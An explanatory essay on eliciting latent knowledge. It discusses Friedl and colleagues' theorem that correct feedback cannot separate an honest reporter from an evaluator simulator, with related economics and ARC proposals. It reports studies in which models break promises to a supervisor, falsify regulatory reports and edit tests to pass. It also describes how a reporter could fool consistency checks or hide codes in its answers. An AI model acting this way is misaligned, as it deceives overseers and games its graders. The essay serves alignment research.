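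This can go wrong even when the AI, like the evaluator, sees only the footage. The AI thinks there is an 8.2% chance of theft, but it is certain that the evaluator will say "still there", so the report that scores best is again 0%. If asked only for its best guess, the AI could honestly answer "still there", but a report of 0% misstates its belief. An evaluator that graded reports by their closeness to its own probability would fix this case, because the best report would be 8.2%. But 8.2% would also be the best report for the 80 thefts that an informed AI knows about.

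Friedl and colleagues prefer to study single answers, partly because language models usually state facts without attaching probabilities. An honest single answer reports the mode, the most probable value, and they note that Heinrich (2014), in *The mode functional is not elicitable*, showed that no scoring rule exists for the mode. Heinrich's result concerns real-valued quantities with a continuous range of possible values, whereas the variables in their framework are discrete, like "sunny" or "overcast". If the result applied to those variables, no reward based on the truth could favour honest answers in general.

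For a discrete variable, a reward of 1 for the true value and 0 for anything else is enough to give the most probable value the highest expected reward, because the expected reward of an answer is the forecaster's probability for it. Heinrich-Mertsching and Fissler (2021), in *Is the mode elicitable relative to unimodal distributions?*, confirm that this rule works for discrete distributions and add that it is essentially the only one that does. Friedl and colleagues rely on the same fact in their example of the referee and the video review. So the remark is a slip, and the theorems do not depend on it.

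The continuous case is different. A temperature has probability zero of being any exact value, so the all-or-nothing rule would give every answer an expected reward of zero. Other rules fail as well. Heinrich-Mertsching and Fissler consider pairs of distributions that are almost flat over the same interval but peak slightly at different points. The correct answers differ, but the average scores under the two distributions are nearly equal, and as the distributions flatten out, any workable rule would have to stop distinguishing the answers. Developers can avoid the problem by asking for the temperature to the nearest degree, which makes the variable discrete again.

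### Yes-men and slanted newspapers

Economists have studied a version of this problem in the workplace. *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast, 1993) showed that workers have a reason to conform to their supervisors' opinions when a firm bases pay on subjective evaluation. *Why Yes Men*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, explains the mechanism. A boss wants to know some number, such as the best setting for a machine. The boss has a rough estimate, and the worker can get a better one with some effort. If nobody will ever learn more than these two estimates, the boss can only base the worker's pay on how close the two estimates are.

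This works up to a point, since a worker who studies the machine carefully will tend to give an answer close to that of a boss who also knows something about it. But the worker can study the boss instead. Suppose careful tests suggest a setting of 70, and the worker then overhears that the boss is thinking of 60. Reporting a number near 60 will earn the worker more, although the boss would learn more from 70. The vault AI has the footage, which puts it in the position of a worker who has overheard everything.

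In this model, a sensible boss would keep quiet until the worker had reported. *Why Yes Men* objects that real bosses with yes-men tend to make their opinions known, and suggests they do so because their own superiors judge them by whether their subordinates agree. An evaluator in AI training would find it hard to keep quiet anyway, because every reward reveals something about how the evaluator judges, and a model may receive many rewards.

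Prendergast found that a firm may do best to give up incentive pay altogether to keep its workers honest. A fixed salary removes the reason to flatter the boss, but also some of the reason to work hard. Developers could similarly limit training to questions they can check. The AI would then have no direct incentive either to simulate the evaluator's mistakes on other questions or to answer them well.

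In Gentzkow and Shapiro (2006), *Media Bias and Reputation*, the pressure to agree comes from customers looking for a reliable newspaper. A reader who is unsure how good a newspaper is will rationally think better of it when its reports match what the reader already expected. Suppose a reader is 90% sure that a certain bank is sound, and thinks a newspaper is equally likely to be always right or to pick its stories by coin toss. If the paper reports that the bank is sound, the reader's confidence that it is a good paper should rise from 50% to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.5), about 64%. If it reports that the bank is failing, that confidence should fall to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.5), about 17%. A good paper that learns the bank is failing might therefore have reason not to report it.

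Gentzkow and Shapiro found that newspapers in this position slant their reports towards their customers' beliefs, and that the slant can leave everyone, including the customers, worse off. Their model predicts less slant when customers get independent evidence about what happened, which is also the idea behind auditing an AI's answers. The newspaper's slant is closer to sycophancy than to evaluation simulation, because it matches what readers expected beforehand. The yes-man is a better comparison for the vault AI, because he matches a boss who has looked at some evidence.

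Economists usually take what people want as given and design payments around it. In a Vickrey auction, for instance, the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid, so bidders do best to bid what the object is worth to them. This works because the winner actually receives the object. An AI in everyday use, by contrast, may receive no reward for its answers, so developers need training to produce an AI that stays honest without one. Friedl and colleagues therefore do not count a payment scheme of this kind as a solution to ELK.

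### Do models come to side with the grader?

The theorem is about agents that already earn the highest possible reward. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, tested whether real training moves models in that direction. They studied reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and training strengthens whatever scores well. The evaluator was a grader, an automated process that scores the model's outputs.

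When the grader rewards the behaviour developers intend, a model that does what its developers intend acts the same as one that does what the grader rewards. To tell the two apart, Højmark and colleagues wanted to change what a model believed about the grader and see whether its behaviour changed too. Putting the grader's preferences in the prompt was unreliable because models sometimes recognised the test. In one transcript, a model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that.

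They therefore implanted the beliefs by training on synthetic documents, the technique that Slocum and colleagues had examined. They made two copies of a model. One copy learned from thousands of invented memos, articles and transcripts in which OpenAI's grader rewards list comprehensions (a compact way to build a list in the programming language Python) while users prefer ordinary loops. For the other copy, they swapped the preferences. The documents described what each party liked and never showed a model acting on it. The measure was the difference

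rate of comprehensions when the grader prefers them and users prefer loops − rate of comprehensions when users prefer them and the grader prefers loops.

A positive difference means the model follows the grader. Højmark and colleagues did the same for two other aspects of coding style, quotation marks and error handling. They also set the grader against OpenAI's leadership and invented European Union laws, which they expected to matter least to a model writing code.

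The documents had to name two opposed parties. In early trials they named only one. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership then read that EU law required comprehensions, concluded that the leadership must endorse EU law, and started using comprehensions. With only one party named, a model might follow the grader simply because it assumed that users wanted the same thing.

To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public weights, to please the grader, the users and the leadership respectively. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified the party each version was trained to please every time. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to that version's training and note that the original model already favoured the grader. They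 may be right, but the failure is a reason to trust the method more for measuring changes between models than for measuring how strongly any one model favours the grader.

The main experiment examined such a change using four checkpoints, versions of the model saved at different stages of one reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3. The run aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. For each checkpoint, the researchers trained 36 copies on different sets of documents and tested them on 14 coding evaluations. On average, later checkpoints sided with the grader more, whichever party opposed it. When the conflict in the documents was between two other parties, such as users and leadership, the results changed comparatively little. This control makes it less likely that later checkpoints had just become better at absorbing documents, or more obedient to authority in general. The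 increase in siding with the grader was clear on short Python tasks and on a task about promises, but smaller and less certain on two of the other main sets.

The task about promises has more at stake than coding style. The model needs a file-editing tool to finish its work, and it can get the necessary permission only by promising a supervisor that it will never use that tool. In one set of documents the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs and OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. In the other set the two are reversed. The models broke their promise at these rates:

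| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 percentage points to 78. The late checkpoint was already breaking its promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any of the documents, so the documents did not teach it to do that. Learning that the grader rewarded honesty changed its behaviour. The early checkpoint broke its promise much less often after either set of documents than before, perhaps because both sets made honesty more prominent. On a second task, which gives the model an incentive to falsify regulatory reports, Højmark and colleagues again found a small difference for the early checkpoint and a large one for the late checkpoint.

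They also tested two models that Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had rewarded for passing automatic tests of their code. Both models had learned to pass by editing the tests. On short Python tasks, the average difference in favour of the grader was 33 percentage points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the version that had learned to cheat. For Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, the difference rose from 2 points to 15. The synthetic documents never mentioned editing tests, so the cheating models seem to have learned something more general than how to edit tests.

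The evidence on o3 comes from one training run of one family of models, mostly on short programming tasks. Højmark and colleagues considered several other explanations for the rise, such as longer reasoning giving a model more chances to remember the documents, and concluded that none accounted for it. They could not rule out that training on the documents changed the models in unintended ways. They also had to adjust the method a good deal before it worked, so a result of zero on a new model would be hard to interpret.

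None of these tests exactly matches the vault problem. The coding tasks don't require the model to report a fact, and a model can break a promise without misreporting what it believes about the world. Falsifying regulatory reports is closer, since the model has the real readings and writes down different ones. But the researchers told the models, through the documents, what the grader rewarded, whereas an evaluation simulator would have to work out for itself which false answers its evaluator will accept.

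## Why correct feedback still does not settle what is learned

Developers might try to avoid an evaluator's mistakes by leaving out the cases that cause them. In the example with 1,000 training cases, they could drop the 80 thefts with a hacked camera and keep the other 920, which the evaluator judges correctly. The honest reporter and the evaluation simulator would then both score 920 out of 920, so the developers could not tell from the scores which one they have.

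According to *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI*, an AI trained on flawless labels has no reason to prefer telling the truth to saying what its questioner thinks is true, so it will decide "for inscrutable AI reasons, or just flip a coin". Friedl and colleagues prove a theorem about this tie. How worrying the theorem is depends largely on whether training settles the tie at random or systematically, even if we can't understand how.

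### Reviewing code

Friedl and colleagues illustrate the tie with an AI that predicts whether pieces of code are correct. A human engineer labels the training examples, and the AI is rewarded for matching the labels. The developers hope it will also catch bugs too subtle for the engineer to notice. This is an attempt at easy-to-hard generalisation, from questions the evaluator can check to questions the evaluator cannot.

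Suppose the training examples are short, their bugs are obvious, and the engineer labels every one correctly. An AI that learned to predict whether code works would score perfectly in training, and so would an AI that learned to predict the engineer's label. Later, somebody submits a function that averages two whole numbers by adding them and halving the sum. It passes every test the engineer thinks of, but it fails when the numbers are so large that the computer cannot store their sum. The first AI would reject the function, while the second would approve it because the engineer would, even if it understood the bug.

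Friedl and colleagues have in mind adversarial code that someone has written to get past the engineer. This makes the example more worrying, because that person would look for the engineer's blind spots. Cases that never came up in training could then be common in use.

### Causal influence diagrams

Friedl and colleagues return to their causal influence diagrams to state the problem in general. The diagram for the code example has nodes for the AI's decision *D* and its reward, and chance nodes for the code, its correctness *Y* and the engineer's verdict *E*. Each chance node has a table giving the probabilities of its possible values for each combination of values of the nodes with arrows into it. The decision node has no table until a policy supplies one. The diagram then determines the probability of every outcome, and therefore the AI's expected reward.

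Replacing some of the tables gives a new distribution, such as one in which subtle bugs are common. A replacement can also add or remove arrows. Friedl and colleagues draw the code example once with an arrow from the code's correctness to the engineer's verdict, which fits obvious bugs, and once without it, which fits subtle ones.

In this framework, an agent is a rule that assigns a policy to every possible distribution. Training can reward only the policies that the agent assigns to the training distributions. Two agents can therefore behave identically throughout training but differently on every other distribution.

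### Different goals with the same training score

Friedl and colleagues use the term "goal-environment ambiguity" for cases where two reward functions have exactly the same optimal policies on every training distribution. Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on a video game in which it was rewarded for collecting a coin that, during training, was always at the end of the level. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent still ran to the end. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) uses this example to show that developers can specify a goal correctly and still get an agent that pursues a different one.

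This failure is called goal misgeneralisation. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes it from specification gaming, in which the designers specified the goal badly. It also differs from incompetence, since the agent in the game was still good at running to the end. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that understanding the world better would help an incompetent agent but could make goal misgeneralisation worse, because the agent would pursue the wrong goal more competently. Likewise, an evaluation simulator with a better model of the engineer would reproduce the engineer's blind spots more exactly.

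Language models can fail in the same way. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) describes experiments in which the right answer to every multiple-choice training question was in position A. All the labels were correct, but the model learned to choose position A.

Friedl and colleagues formally define an agent as goal misgeneralising when its policies are optimal for the training reward on the training distributions but, on some new distributions, are optimal for a different reward and very poor by the training reward. By Lemma 1, a training strategy may output such an agent under two conditions. The first is that the strategy may output any agent that earns the highest possible reward in training. The second is that the environment is ambiguous between the training reward and another reward that substantially diverges from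 it, which means that on some distribution every policy that is best for the other reward does very badly by the training reward.

The proof uses an agent whose policies are optimal for the other reward on every distribution. Because of the ambiguity, its policies in training are also optimal for the training reward, so the strategy may output this agent. Because the rewards diverge, the agent does very badly on some distribution. The lemma applies equally well outside honesty, for example to the coin.

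An agent's knowledge of its environment does not determine whether it learns to be an honest reporter or a simulator either. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024), the source of the theorem that Friedl and colleagues use, notes that an agent's causal model can help it find good policies for any objective defined on its environment. An accurate model of the vault would therefore be as useful to the simulator as to the honest reporter.

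In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) built a small language model whose later behaviour differed sharply from what training had rewarded. They first taught the model to answer as one of two characters. Alice answers questions marked "Distribution: A" and refuses those marked "Distribution: B", while Bob does the reverse. They then rewarded correct answers to questions marked A. Accuracy on those questions rose from 40% to 63%. When the same questions were marked B, accuracy fell from 40% to zero, because the model now nearly always answered as Alice. A third character who answered everything would have earned as much reward as Alice, but the researchers had not taught the model to play one. They designed the model to fail in this way, so the result shows only that such failures are possible.

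### Theorem 5.2 and its proof

Theorem 5.2 applies Lemma 1 to evaluators. It has four premises:

- The AI earns 1 when its answer matches the evaluator's best guess and 0 otherwise.
- The evaluator makes no mistakes on the training distributions.
- The evaluator does make mistakes on some other distribution.
- The training strategy is indifferent between agents that are robustly capable, meaning that they earn the highest possible reward in training.

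The conclusion is that training may output the evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent. The proof goes as follows:

1. Compare two reward functions. The honest reward pays 1 if the answer is the most probable true value, given what the AI observes. The agreement reward pays 1 if the answer matches the verdict.
2. Since the evaluator makes no mistakes in training, the most probable verdict there is always the most probable true value as well. The same answers are best for both rewards, so the environment is ambiguous between them.
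3. On the other distribution, there is a situation in which the most probable verdict is *y*ᴱ and the most probable true value is *y*\*. An agent that is best by the agreement reward answers *y*ᴱ there, and an agent that is best by the honest reward answers *y*\*.
4. By Lemma 1, an agent that maximises agreement everywhere is among those that training may output. That agent is the evaluation simulator.

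In the vault, the 920 cases cover step 2 and a hacked camera covers step 3. The proof needs a little more detail there, because a single disagreement need not make the two rewards diverge substantially. If hidden thefts were one case in a million, the simulator would lose almost no honest reward. But Friedl and colleagues can choose the distribution, and the simulator would always be wrong on one consisting entirely of hidden thefts.

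Calling the simulator a case of goal misgeneralisation is also odd, because an agent goal misgeneralises, by definition, if it does badly by the training reward on new distributions. The training reward in Theorem 5.2 is agreement with the evaluator, and the simulator keeps agreeing with the evaluator everywhere. Under this definition, the honest reporter is the one that abandons the training goal. The proof avoids this problem by treating the honest reward as the goal. The conclusion still holds, since the two rewards have the same best policies in training, but the simulator departs only from what the developers wanted, not from what they rewarded.

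### Testing the premises

Every label and both scores would stay the same if an infallible reviewer labelled the 920 cases instead of the evaluator. To break the tie between the scores, the developers would need a training case in which the truth and the evaluator's verdict differ.

Assuming that training contains no mistakes favours the developers. With a single learnable mistake, Theorem 5.1 would apply and the simulator would score higher. Christiano and colleagues also set human mistakes aside for most of their report, because they think the problem is serious enough without them. In the proof, "no mistakes" means only that the most probable verdict is always the most probable true value. An engineer who mislabels a random 20% of snippets would satisfy that condition, so the proof also covers some noisy feedback.

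The premise that the evaluator errs somewhere else is easy to satisfy. Friedl and colleagues count every change to the probability tables as a distribution, even one that nobody is likely to encounter, so almost any real evaluator would be wrong on some distributions. The theorem therefore doesn't show that the simulator will do damage in use. If nobody submits code that exploits the engineer's blind spots, a simulation of the engineer works well as a code reviewer.

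Most of the disagreement should be about the premise that the training strategy is indifferent. Friedl and colleagues call a strategy indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it may output either. The proof shows only that the simulator ties for the top score. The conclusion that an indifferent strategy may output the simulator then follows directly from the definition.

In this framework, a training algorithm maps a dataset and an initial agent to a trained agent, so the same inputs always give the same result. The words "for all the developers know" matter because the "may" in the theorem describes the developers' ignorance of that result. If they learned enough about training to predict it, the premise could become false without any change to the training.

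If indifference instead means that training does not favour one top scorer over another, real methods are not indifferent. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to find an object in a maze, such as a red cross. In the simplest version, the maze held only one object, so an agent could earn full reward by going to red things, to crosses or to any object at all. The researchers then put 108 agents in mazes with two objects and recorded which they reached first, for 276 different pairs. The choices were far from random, and when the researchers gave each object a single score for each agent, the scores correctly predicted the more popular object in about 90% of held-back pairs. Shape generally mattered more than colour, and agents were drawn most strongly to crosses. In agents trained on one goal and then another, preferences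 from the first stage often survived the second.

Barzdukas and colleagues show mathematically how a starting preference can grow. They imagine a model that follows policy *i* with probability *w*ᵢ and earns an average reward of *r*ᵢ when it does. Let *r̄* be the average reward of the whole mixture and *r*\* the highest reward that any of the policies earns. If gradient ascent adjusts the mixture, then for two policies that both earn *r*\*,

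rate of change of log(*w*₁/*w*₂) = (*w*₁ − *w*₂)(*r*\* − *r̄*).

The right-hand side is positive if policy 1 is already more common and the mixture still contains something worse. So the more common policy's lead grows, although both policies earn the same reward. In an invented example, a model initially acts as an evaluation simulator 30% of the time, an honest reporter 20% of the time, and something that earns less reward the other 50%. By the time the worst policy is down to 1%, these equations put the simulator at about 82% and the honest reporter at 17%. Swapping their starting shares would swap these results. The equations are very simplified, because real training also changes the policies themselves.

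Simplicity probably also influences what is learned. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies in which neural networks fitted simpler functions earlier in training. Developers can hope that the behaviour they intend is the simplest one that fits their feedback, but Theorem 5.2 has no bearing on whether honest reporting is simpler than simulating an evaluator.

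The theorem also doesn't say how likely a method is to produce a simulator. A method that did so once in a million runs would satisfy "may output" as well as one that always did. Christiano and colleagues write that it isn't obvious which reporter gradient descent would find, which is enough to worry them. They want either an argument that the method won't fail or a different method. That seems reasonable for a system whose failures would be hard to notice, but it isn't a reason to predict failure.

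### What the abstract adds

Friedl and colleagues' abstract states the result more strongly than their theorem does. According to the abstract, no feedback-based strategy that "depends only on agent behaviour" can produce an honest agent with certainty, even if the feedback is perfect. The abstract does not mention indifference, though the paper's conclusion does.

The abstract's wording excludes some cases that the theorem allows. One is a program that ignores its data and always outputs the same agent, which happens to be honest. This program counts as a training strategy under the formal definition, its feedback uses only behaviour, and it always produces an honest agent, although nobody knows how to write such a program. A more realistic exception is a method that leaves an agent unchanged once it has a perfect score. If the method started with an honest reporter, it would end with one.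 Friedl and colleagues define when an algorithm classifies an agent as needing no improvement, but they don't use this definition to qualify the abstract.

Even if the reward in ordinary training depends only on behaviour, the updates also depend on the model's internal numbers, which gradient descent uses to calculate how to change it. Those numbers can be very different in two models that give the same answers. But a method that rewarded some internal feature would still not distinguish between the two reporters if both had that feature, so the theorem would apply to it even though the abstract's wording does not cover it.

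Correct feedback on behaviour cannot by itself favour an honest agent over a simulator. Any tendency to learn one rather than the other has to come from somewhere else, such as the starting model, the training algorithm or feedback on the model's internal states.

### Isn't all learning like this?

Many different rules fit any set of examples. A reporter might tell the truth until 2030 and from then on say every Tuesday that the diamond is safe, whether or not it is. It too would score 920 out of 920, and an argument like Lemma 1's would show that an indifferent strategy may output it. Nobody worries about this reporter. If the theorem showed only that examples don't determine a rule, it would be no more informative about honesty than about recognising cats.

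Christiano and colleagues call the evaluation simulator "in some sense the correct way to produce labels", because it copies the process that produced them. One more example could rule out a reporter with an odd rule about Tuesdays, which fits the data only by luck. But more labels from the same evaluator would not rule out the simulator, because it fits every label that evaluator will ever give, including the wrong ones.

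The usual remedy for ambiguity, training on examples that distinguish the possible rules, is therefore hard to apply here. Langosco and colleagues could have moved the coin in their game during training, and the developers of a multiple-choice model can shuffle the answers. The vault's owners would need correctly labelled examples of hidden thefts, but their evaluator cannot label those cases correctly.

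Christiano and colleagues consider staging cases in which one person operates the vault and tries to fool another, with the operator supplying the labels. Suppose people could think of a hundred weaknesses in the camera's software if they looked. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42 and exploits number 9. An observer checks numbers 12, 17 and 90, finds nothing wrong and concludes that the diamond is safe. A reporter that simulated this observer would lose points. But a reporter that simulated a more careful person, who checks all hundred weaknesses, would give the operator's answer and again score as well as the honest reporter.

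The owners could then use AI assistants to teach people more about cameras, so that they could stage and label more sophisticated thefts. Christiano and colleagues reply that a reporter could simulate these better-informed people as well. Better labels would improve the simulation without guaranteeing an honest reporter. The simulator would still miss an attack that relied on something nobody had learned, such as an obscure fact about transistors that lets a thief corrupt the computer's memory.

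This is a good answer to the charge that the theorem is trivial. But the series of examples is more encouraging than Christiano and colleagues allow, because each improvement leaves fewer thefts that could fool the simulator. They discount this because they want a method that works in the worst case. Someone who only needed to review code might be quite happy with a simulation of the world's best engineers working with plenty of time and good tools.

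### Two simplifying assumptions

The tie arises even though Friedl and colleagues assume that the AI and the developers share a list of variables, so it does not depend on difficulty translating between their concepts.

Theorem 5.1 also assumes that the AI's answer affects nothing else that influences the reward. Friedl and colleagues do not list Theorem 5.2 among the results that make this assumption, and Lemma 1 requires only that a suitable agent exists. Even so, step 2 compares the AI's possible answers with a verdict that does not depend on them.

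### Work since the theorem

Nobody seems to have published a direct reply to Theorem 5.2 between June and early December 2026, but two papers from that summer deal with the same difficulty.

Harris and colleagues accept that a model will learn about its evaluator, and they try to make use of this. During training they tell the model how reliable the evaluator is, and when they want the model's real answers, they describe an ideal evaluator. In one experiment, a model had to judge whether a user had added two numbers correctly. The reward for agreeing with a wrong sum varied with the evaluator's "suggestibility", which the prompt stated as a percentage. After training with values from 50% to 150%, the researchers set the suggestibility to 0%. The model then accepted wrong sums about 22% of the time, compared with 48% for a model trained without the descriptions. The 22% is an average over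 nine runs that differed only in their random seed. Six learned to follow the description, and three stayed sycophantic. Since the training included no evaluator below 50%, the rewards did not determine what a model should do at 0%.

Francis Rhys Ward, a co-author of the theorem, also worked on a proposal that changes more of the set-up. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI that learns to explain a fixed body of data and is not rewarded for pleasing an evaluator. Before training, a separate process rewrites most documents as records of who said what. Only direct measurements, the results of computations and proven statements appear as plain facts. When a source makes a claim, the AI has to treat the claim's truth as one possible explanation of why the source made it. In the code example, "the engineer called this code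 correct" and "this code is correct" would be separate statements with separate probabilities, and developers could ask about either.

This gives the honest answer and the simulated one different names, which ordinary feedback does not. But the AI may never observe whether a given piece of code is correct, so something else has to make "this code is correct" refer to the code rather than the engineer's opinion. Bengio and colleagues assume that training will favor facts as explanations because a single fact can compactly account for what many sources say. In the terms of Theorem 5.2, they assume that training will not be indifferent. They say this premise needs testing. They also acknowledge that their design only partly solves ELK, since a network could hold beliefs that it never puts into words.

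## Whether training favours honest answers

When two reporters earn the same score, which one training produces depends on the method's inductive bias, its tendency to find one solution rather than another that fits the data equally well. Developers who cannot separate the scores by adding labels may still hope that the honest reporter is easier to learn.

Christiano and colleagues find this hope plausible at first sight, because the predictor has already worked out where the diamond is and an honest reporter only has to put that into words. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) argue similarly in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* that a model able to write complicated code should have some idea whether the code does what the user asked, so training only has to bring out what the model already knows.

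But the model may also already represent people well. A language model learns by predicting text that people wrote, mistakes included, so it gets a lot of practice at predicting what somebody would say. Burns and colleagues expect future models to be very good at this, and they warn that simple training on human labels might produce models that imitate the people who gave the labels. If the facts and the evaluator's opinion are both available inside the model, it is hard to say in general which is easier to extract.

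### Penalties on complexity and computation

Christiano and colleagues looked for a penalty, or regulariser, that would tilt the balance towards the honest reporter. Training would then minimise

error on the labelled answers + *λ* × penalty,

where *λ* sets the weight of the penalty. If both reporters answer every labelled question correctly, the first term is the same for both and any positive *λ* lets the penalty decide. If the labels contain learnable mistakes, the penalty also has to outweigh the simulator's higher score, which was 80 points in the illustration with 1,000 cases.

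The obvious way to try to favour honest answers is to penalise complexity. A simulator has to contain a whole model of how the evaluator thinks, while an honest reporter needs only a definition of each human concept in terms of the predictor's variables. Designers could increase this difference in complexity by training a separate reporter for a single question, such as where the diamond is.

The counterexample is a very large predictor. The evaluator's thinking is equally complicated whatever the AI is like, but the definitions needed to translate the AI's concepts into ours get longer as those concepts diverge from ours. If the predictor represents the world as solid objects, a reporter can count the people in a room fairly easily. If it uses molecules, atoms or fields, each further layer lengthens the translation, until simulating a person is simpler than translating. Christiano and colleagues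 admit that this example is not very realistic, though they think translation could already be complicated for existing networks. A complexity penalty on the reporter alone would also miss any model of people that the predictor already contains, because the simulator could use that model without increasing the penalty.

Penalising computation time looks more promising, because the honest reporter can reuse conclusions that the predictor has reached. But looking things up can also be slow if the predictor has 10¹³ variables and an answer depends on many of them. The simulator only has to reason well enough to answer the training questions. Decrypting a message would take the simulator far too long, but the honest reporter can't answer either if the predictor has not broken the code. Designers would need questions that are hard to work out from the footage but quick to look up in the predictor,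 and people would still have to label them correctly. Christiano and colleagues could not rule out that somebody will find such questions, and left the problem for further research.

### The robber who hacks the camera first

The predictor computes what happens in the room before it computes the footage. An honest reporter can use the earlier conclusions, whereas a simulator needs the footage. Designers could therefore penalise a reporter for its own computation plus all the computation the predictor must do before the reporter can answer.

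Suppose the predictor processes ten minutes of events in order, and a reporter loses *t* points for reading its conclusions up to minute *t*. A thief puts up a screen showing the diamond and takes the real one at minute 3. At minute 9 the screen rips, so the people watching correctly label the diamond as gone. The honest reporter can answer after reading up to minute 3. The simulator has to read all ten minutes to find out what the people will see, so its penalty is more than three times as large.

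Now take a more careful thief, who hacks the camera at minute 1 so well that nobody will ever notice. At minute 3 he decides whether to take the diamond. The honest reporter has to wait for his decision, but a reporter interested only in what people will believe can answer at once, since they will believe that the diamond is there. Christiano and colleagues therefore consider a reporter that takes a shortcut. It reads the predictor's conclusions in order and stops as soon as it can tell either what is true or what people will believe, whichever comes first. With these invented costs, the three reporters compare as follows:

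| Case | Honest reporter | Plain simulator | Shortcut reporter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training: theft at minute 3, screen rips at minute 9 | "Gone", costs 3 | "Gone", costs 10 | "Gone", costs 3 |
| Training: camera hacked at minute 1, thief gives up at minute 3 | "Still there", costs 3 | "Still there", costs 10 | "Still there", costs 1 |
| Later: camera hacked at minute 1, theft at minute 3 | "Gone", costs 3 | "Still there", costs 10 | "Still there", costs 1 |

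The honest reporter, the plain simulator and the shortcut reporter all give the right answers in training, with total penalties of 6, 20 and 4. The penalty therefore rules out the plain simulator, but it also favours the shortcut reporter over the honest one. Without the second case, the honest and shortcut reporters would tie. People would label that case correctly without knowing about the hack, so even a flawless set of labels could include it.

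The penalty still helps in some cases. In this illustration, the shortcut reporter would be honest about a thief who took the diamond first and tampered with the camera afterwards. It is dishonest only when the deception is in place before the theft, but a competent thief has good reason to work in that order.

### Comparing predictors and comparing answers

Another proposal relies on an honest reporter translating the variables of one particular predictor. To tell whether there is a diamond in the room, the reporter might check whether the predictor's 38th and 187th variables are equal. Its answers would be meaningless if it were attached to a predictor with different variables. A simulator needs only the footage, so it would work with any predictor that represents footage in the same way. Designers could estimate how many predictors a reporter works with and penalise it for a high number.

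A simulator can avoid this penalty by storing a description of the predictor it expects and answering at random if it is attached to a different one. Storing the description makes the simulator more complex, which might be enough to rule it out if the predictor were complicated to describe. But the predictor could consist of a few physical laws applied to an enormous number of atoms. Those laws are short, so the check would add little complexity, while finding a diamond among all those atoms could still take a long translation.

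Designers could also compare a reporter's answers across different inputs. Suppose two plans have nearly the same actions and footage, but the tampering is obvious in only one of them. A reporter that mentions tampering only in that one looks suspicious, even though each answer looks reasonable alone. To pass many such comparisons, a dishonest reporter would have to keep its answers consistent with each other, which might take more computation than answering honestly.

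Christiano and colleagues suspect that some dishonest strategy would always pass the consistency checks, since otherwise the checks alone would be enough to establish the truth. They also suspect that a reporter could sometimes find such a strategy with little computation, because how hard it is to look consistent depends mostly on the people checking and much less on the size of the predictor. They call this argument "very far from watertight", and it seems weaker than the one about the careful thief, where it is easy to describe a dishonest reporter that needs less computation than an honest one.

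### What the prize contest added

The Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* combines the known counterexamples into one imagined world, in which the predictor is enormous but has a short description, translation is slow and complicated, and simulating a person is easy. Requiring all of these at once is quite demanding. The center awarded 32 prizes, and most submissions explored ideas it had already considered.

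A simulator gives the same answer whenever the footage is the same, so one family of proposals rewards reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's internal state. In the counterexample from the Alignment Research Center's account of the results, the reporter uses this state as a random seed (the number from which a computer generates random-looking choices). It works out which situations a person would consider possible given the footage and how likely each one is, then uses the seed to pick one.

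In the earlier illustration, 80 of the 980 cases in which the camera shows a diamond were hidden thefts. A reporter of this kind would say "gone" in about 80 of these cases, so its answers would vary about as much as an honest reporter's. But it would choose those cases without regard to what happened, and only six or seven of them would be real thefts. Designers who reward variation also need a way to ensure that the answers vary with what happened to the diamond.

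Some contestants proposed rewarding the reporter more when a second AI could reconstruct the predictor's internal state from the reporter's answers. If the second AI had limited computing power, random-looking answers would be of little help to it. However, the reporter could hide a code in its choice of words. Restricting it to short answers and checking them for consistency would make that harder, but it could still encode information in claims that nobody can check, such as what is happening on the far side of the Moon. ARC considered it a substantial extra assumption that the reporter could do this, and gave prizes to proposals that forced ARC to make such an assumption.

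Sam Marks proposed requiring a reporter's answers to change gradually. Suppose a thief puts up his screen in one second, then in half a second, then in a quarter, until it goes up between two frames of video. An honest reporter describes the last two attempts in almost the same way, but a simulator suddenly switches from reporting a theft to reporting none. However, it is hard to measure how similar two situations are. If the predictor stores its knowledge as sentences, inserting the word "not" barely changes its internal state but greatly changes the world it describes.

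Other contestants wanted to start with a weak predictor, for which honesty may be the simplest policy, and then strengthen it in small steps while penalising large changes to the reporter. Alignment Research Center compares this to a common view among machine learning researchers that a system which is honest early in training will stay honest, because small updates are enough to keep it so. The counterexample is a predictor that acquires a second way of predicting the world, using concepts unrelated to the first. Extending the honest translation to these new concepts could be harder than adding a simulator of the evaluator to handle them. The resulting reporter would translate some of the predictor's concepts honestly and simulate the evaluator for the rest. Such a mixture seems more likely in practice than a reporter that is entirely honest or one that only simulates the evaluator.

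### What ARC has done since

Christiano and colleagues were fairly optimistic after studying the penalties. They had first thought the core of the problem would be finding any training objective that favoured the honest reporter. By the end of the report, they thought several of their penalties could handle the simplest version of the simulator, and they were no longer sure that any fundamental difficulty remained. Christiano gave perhaps a 50% chance that a solution that works in the worst case is possible, and a 25% chance of major progress within a year. The first estimate concerns only the worst case, so it doesn't imply a 50% chance that ordinary systems will be dishonest.

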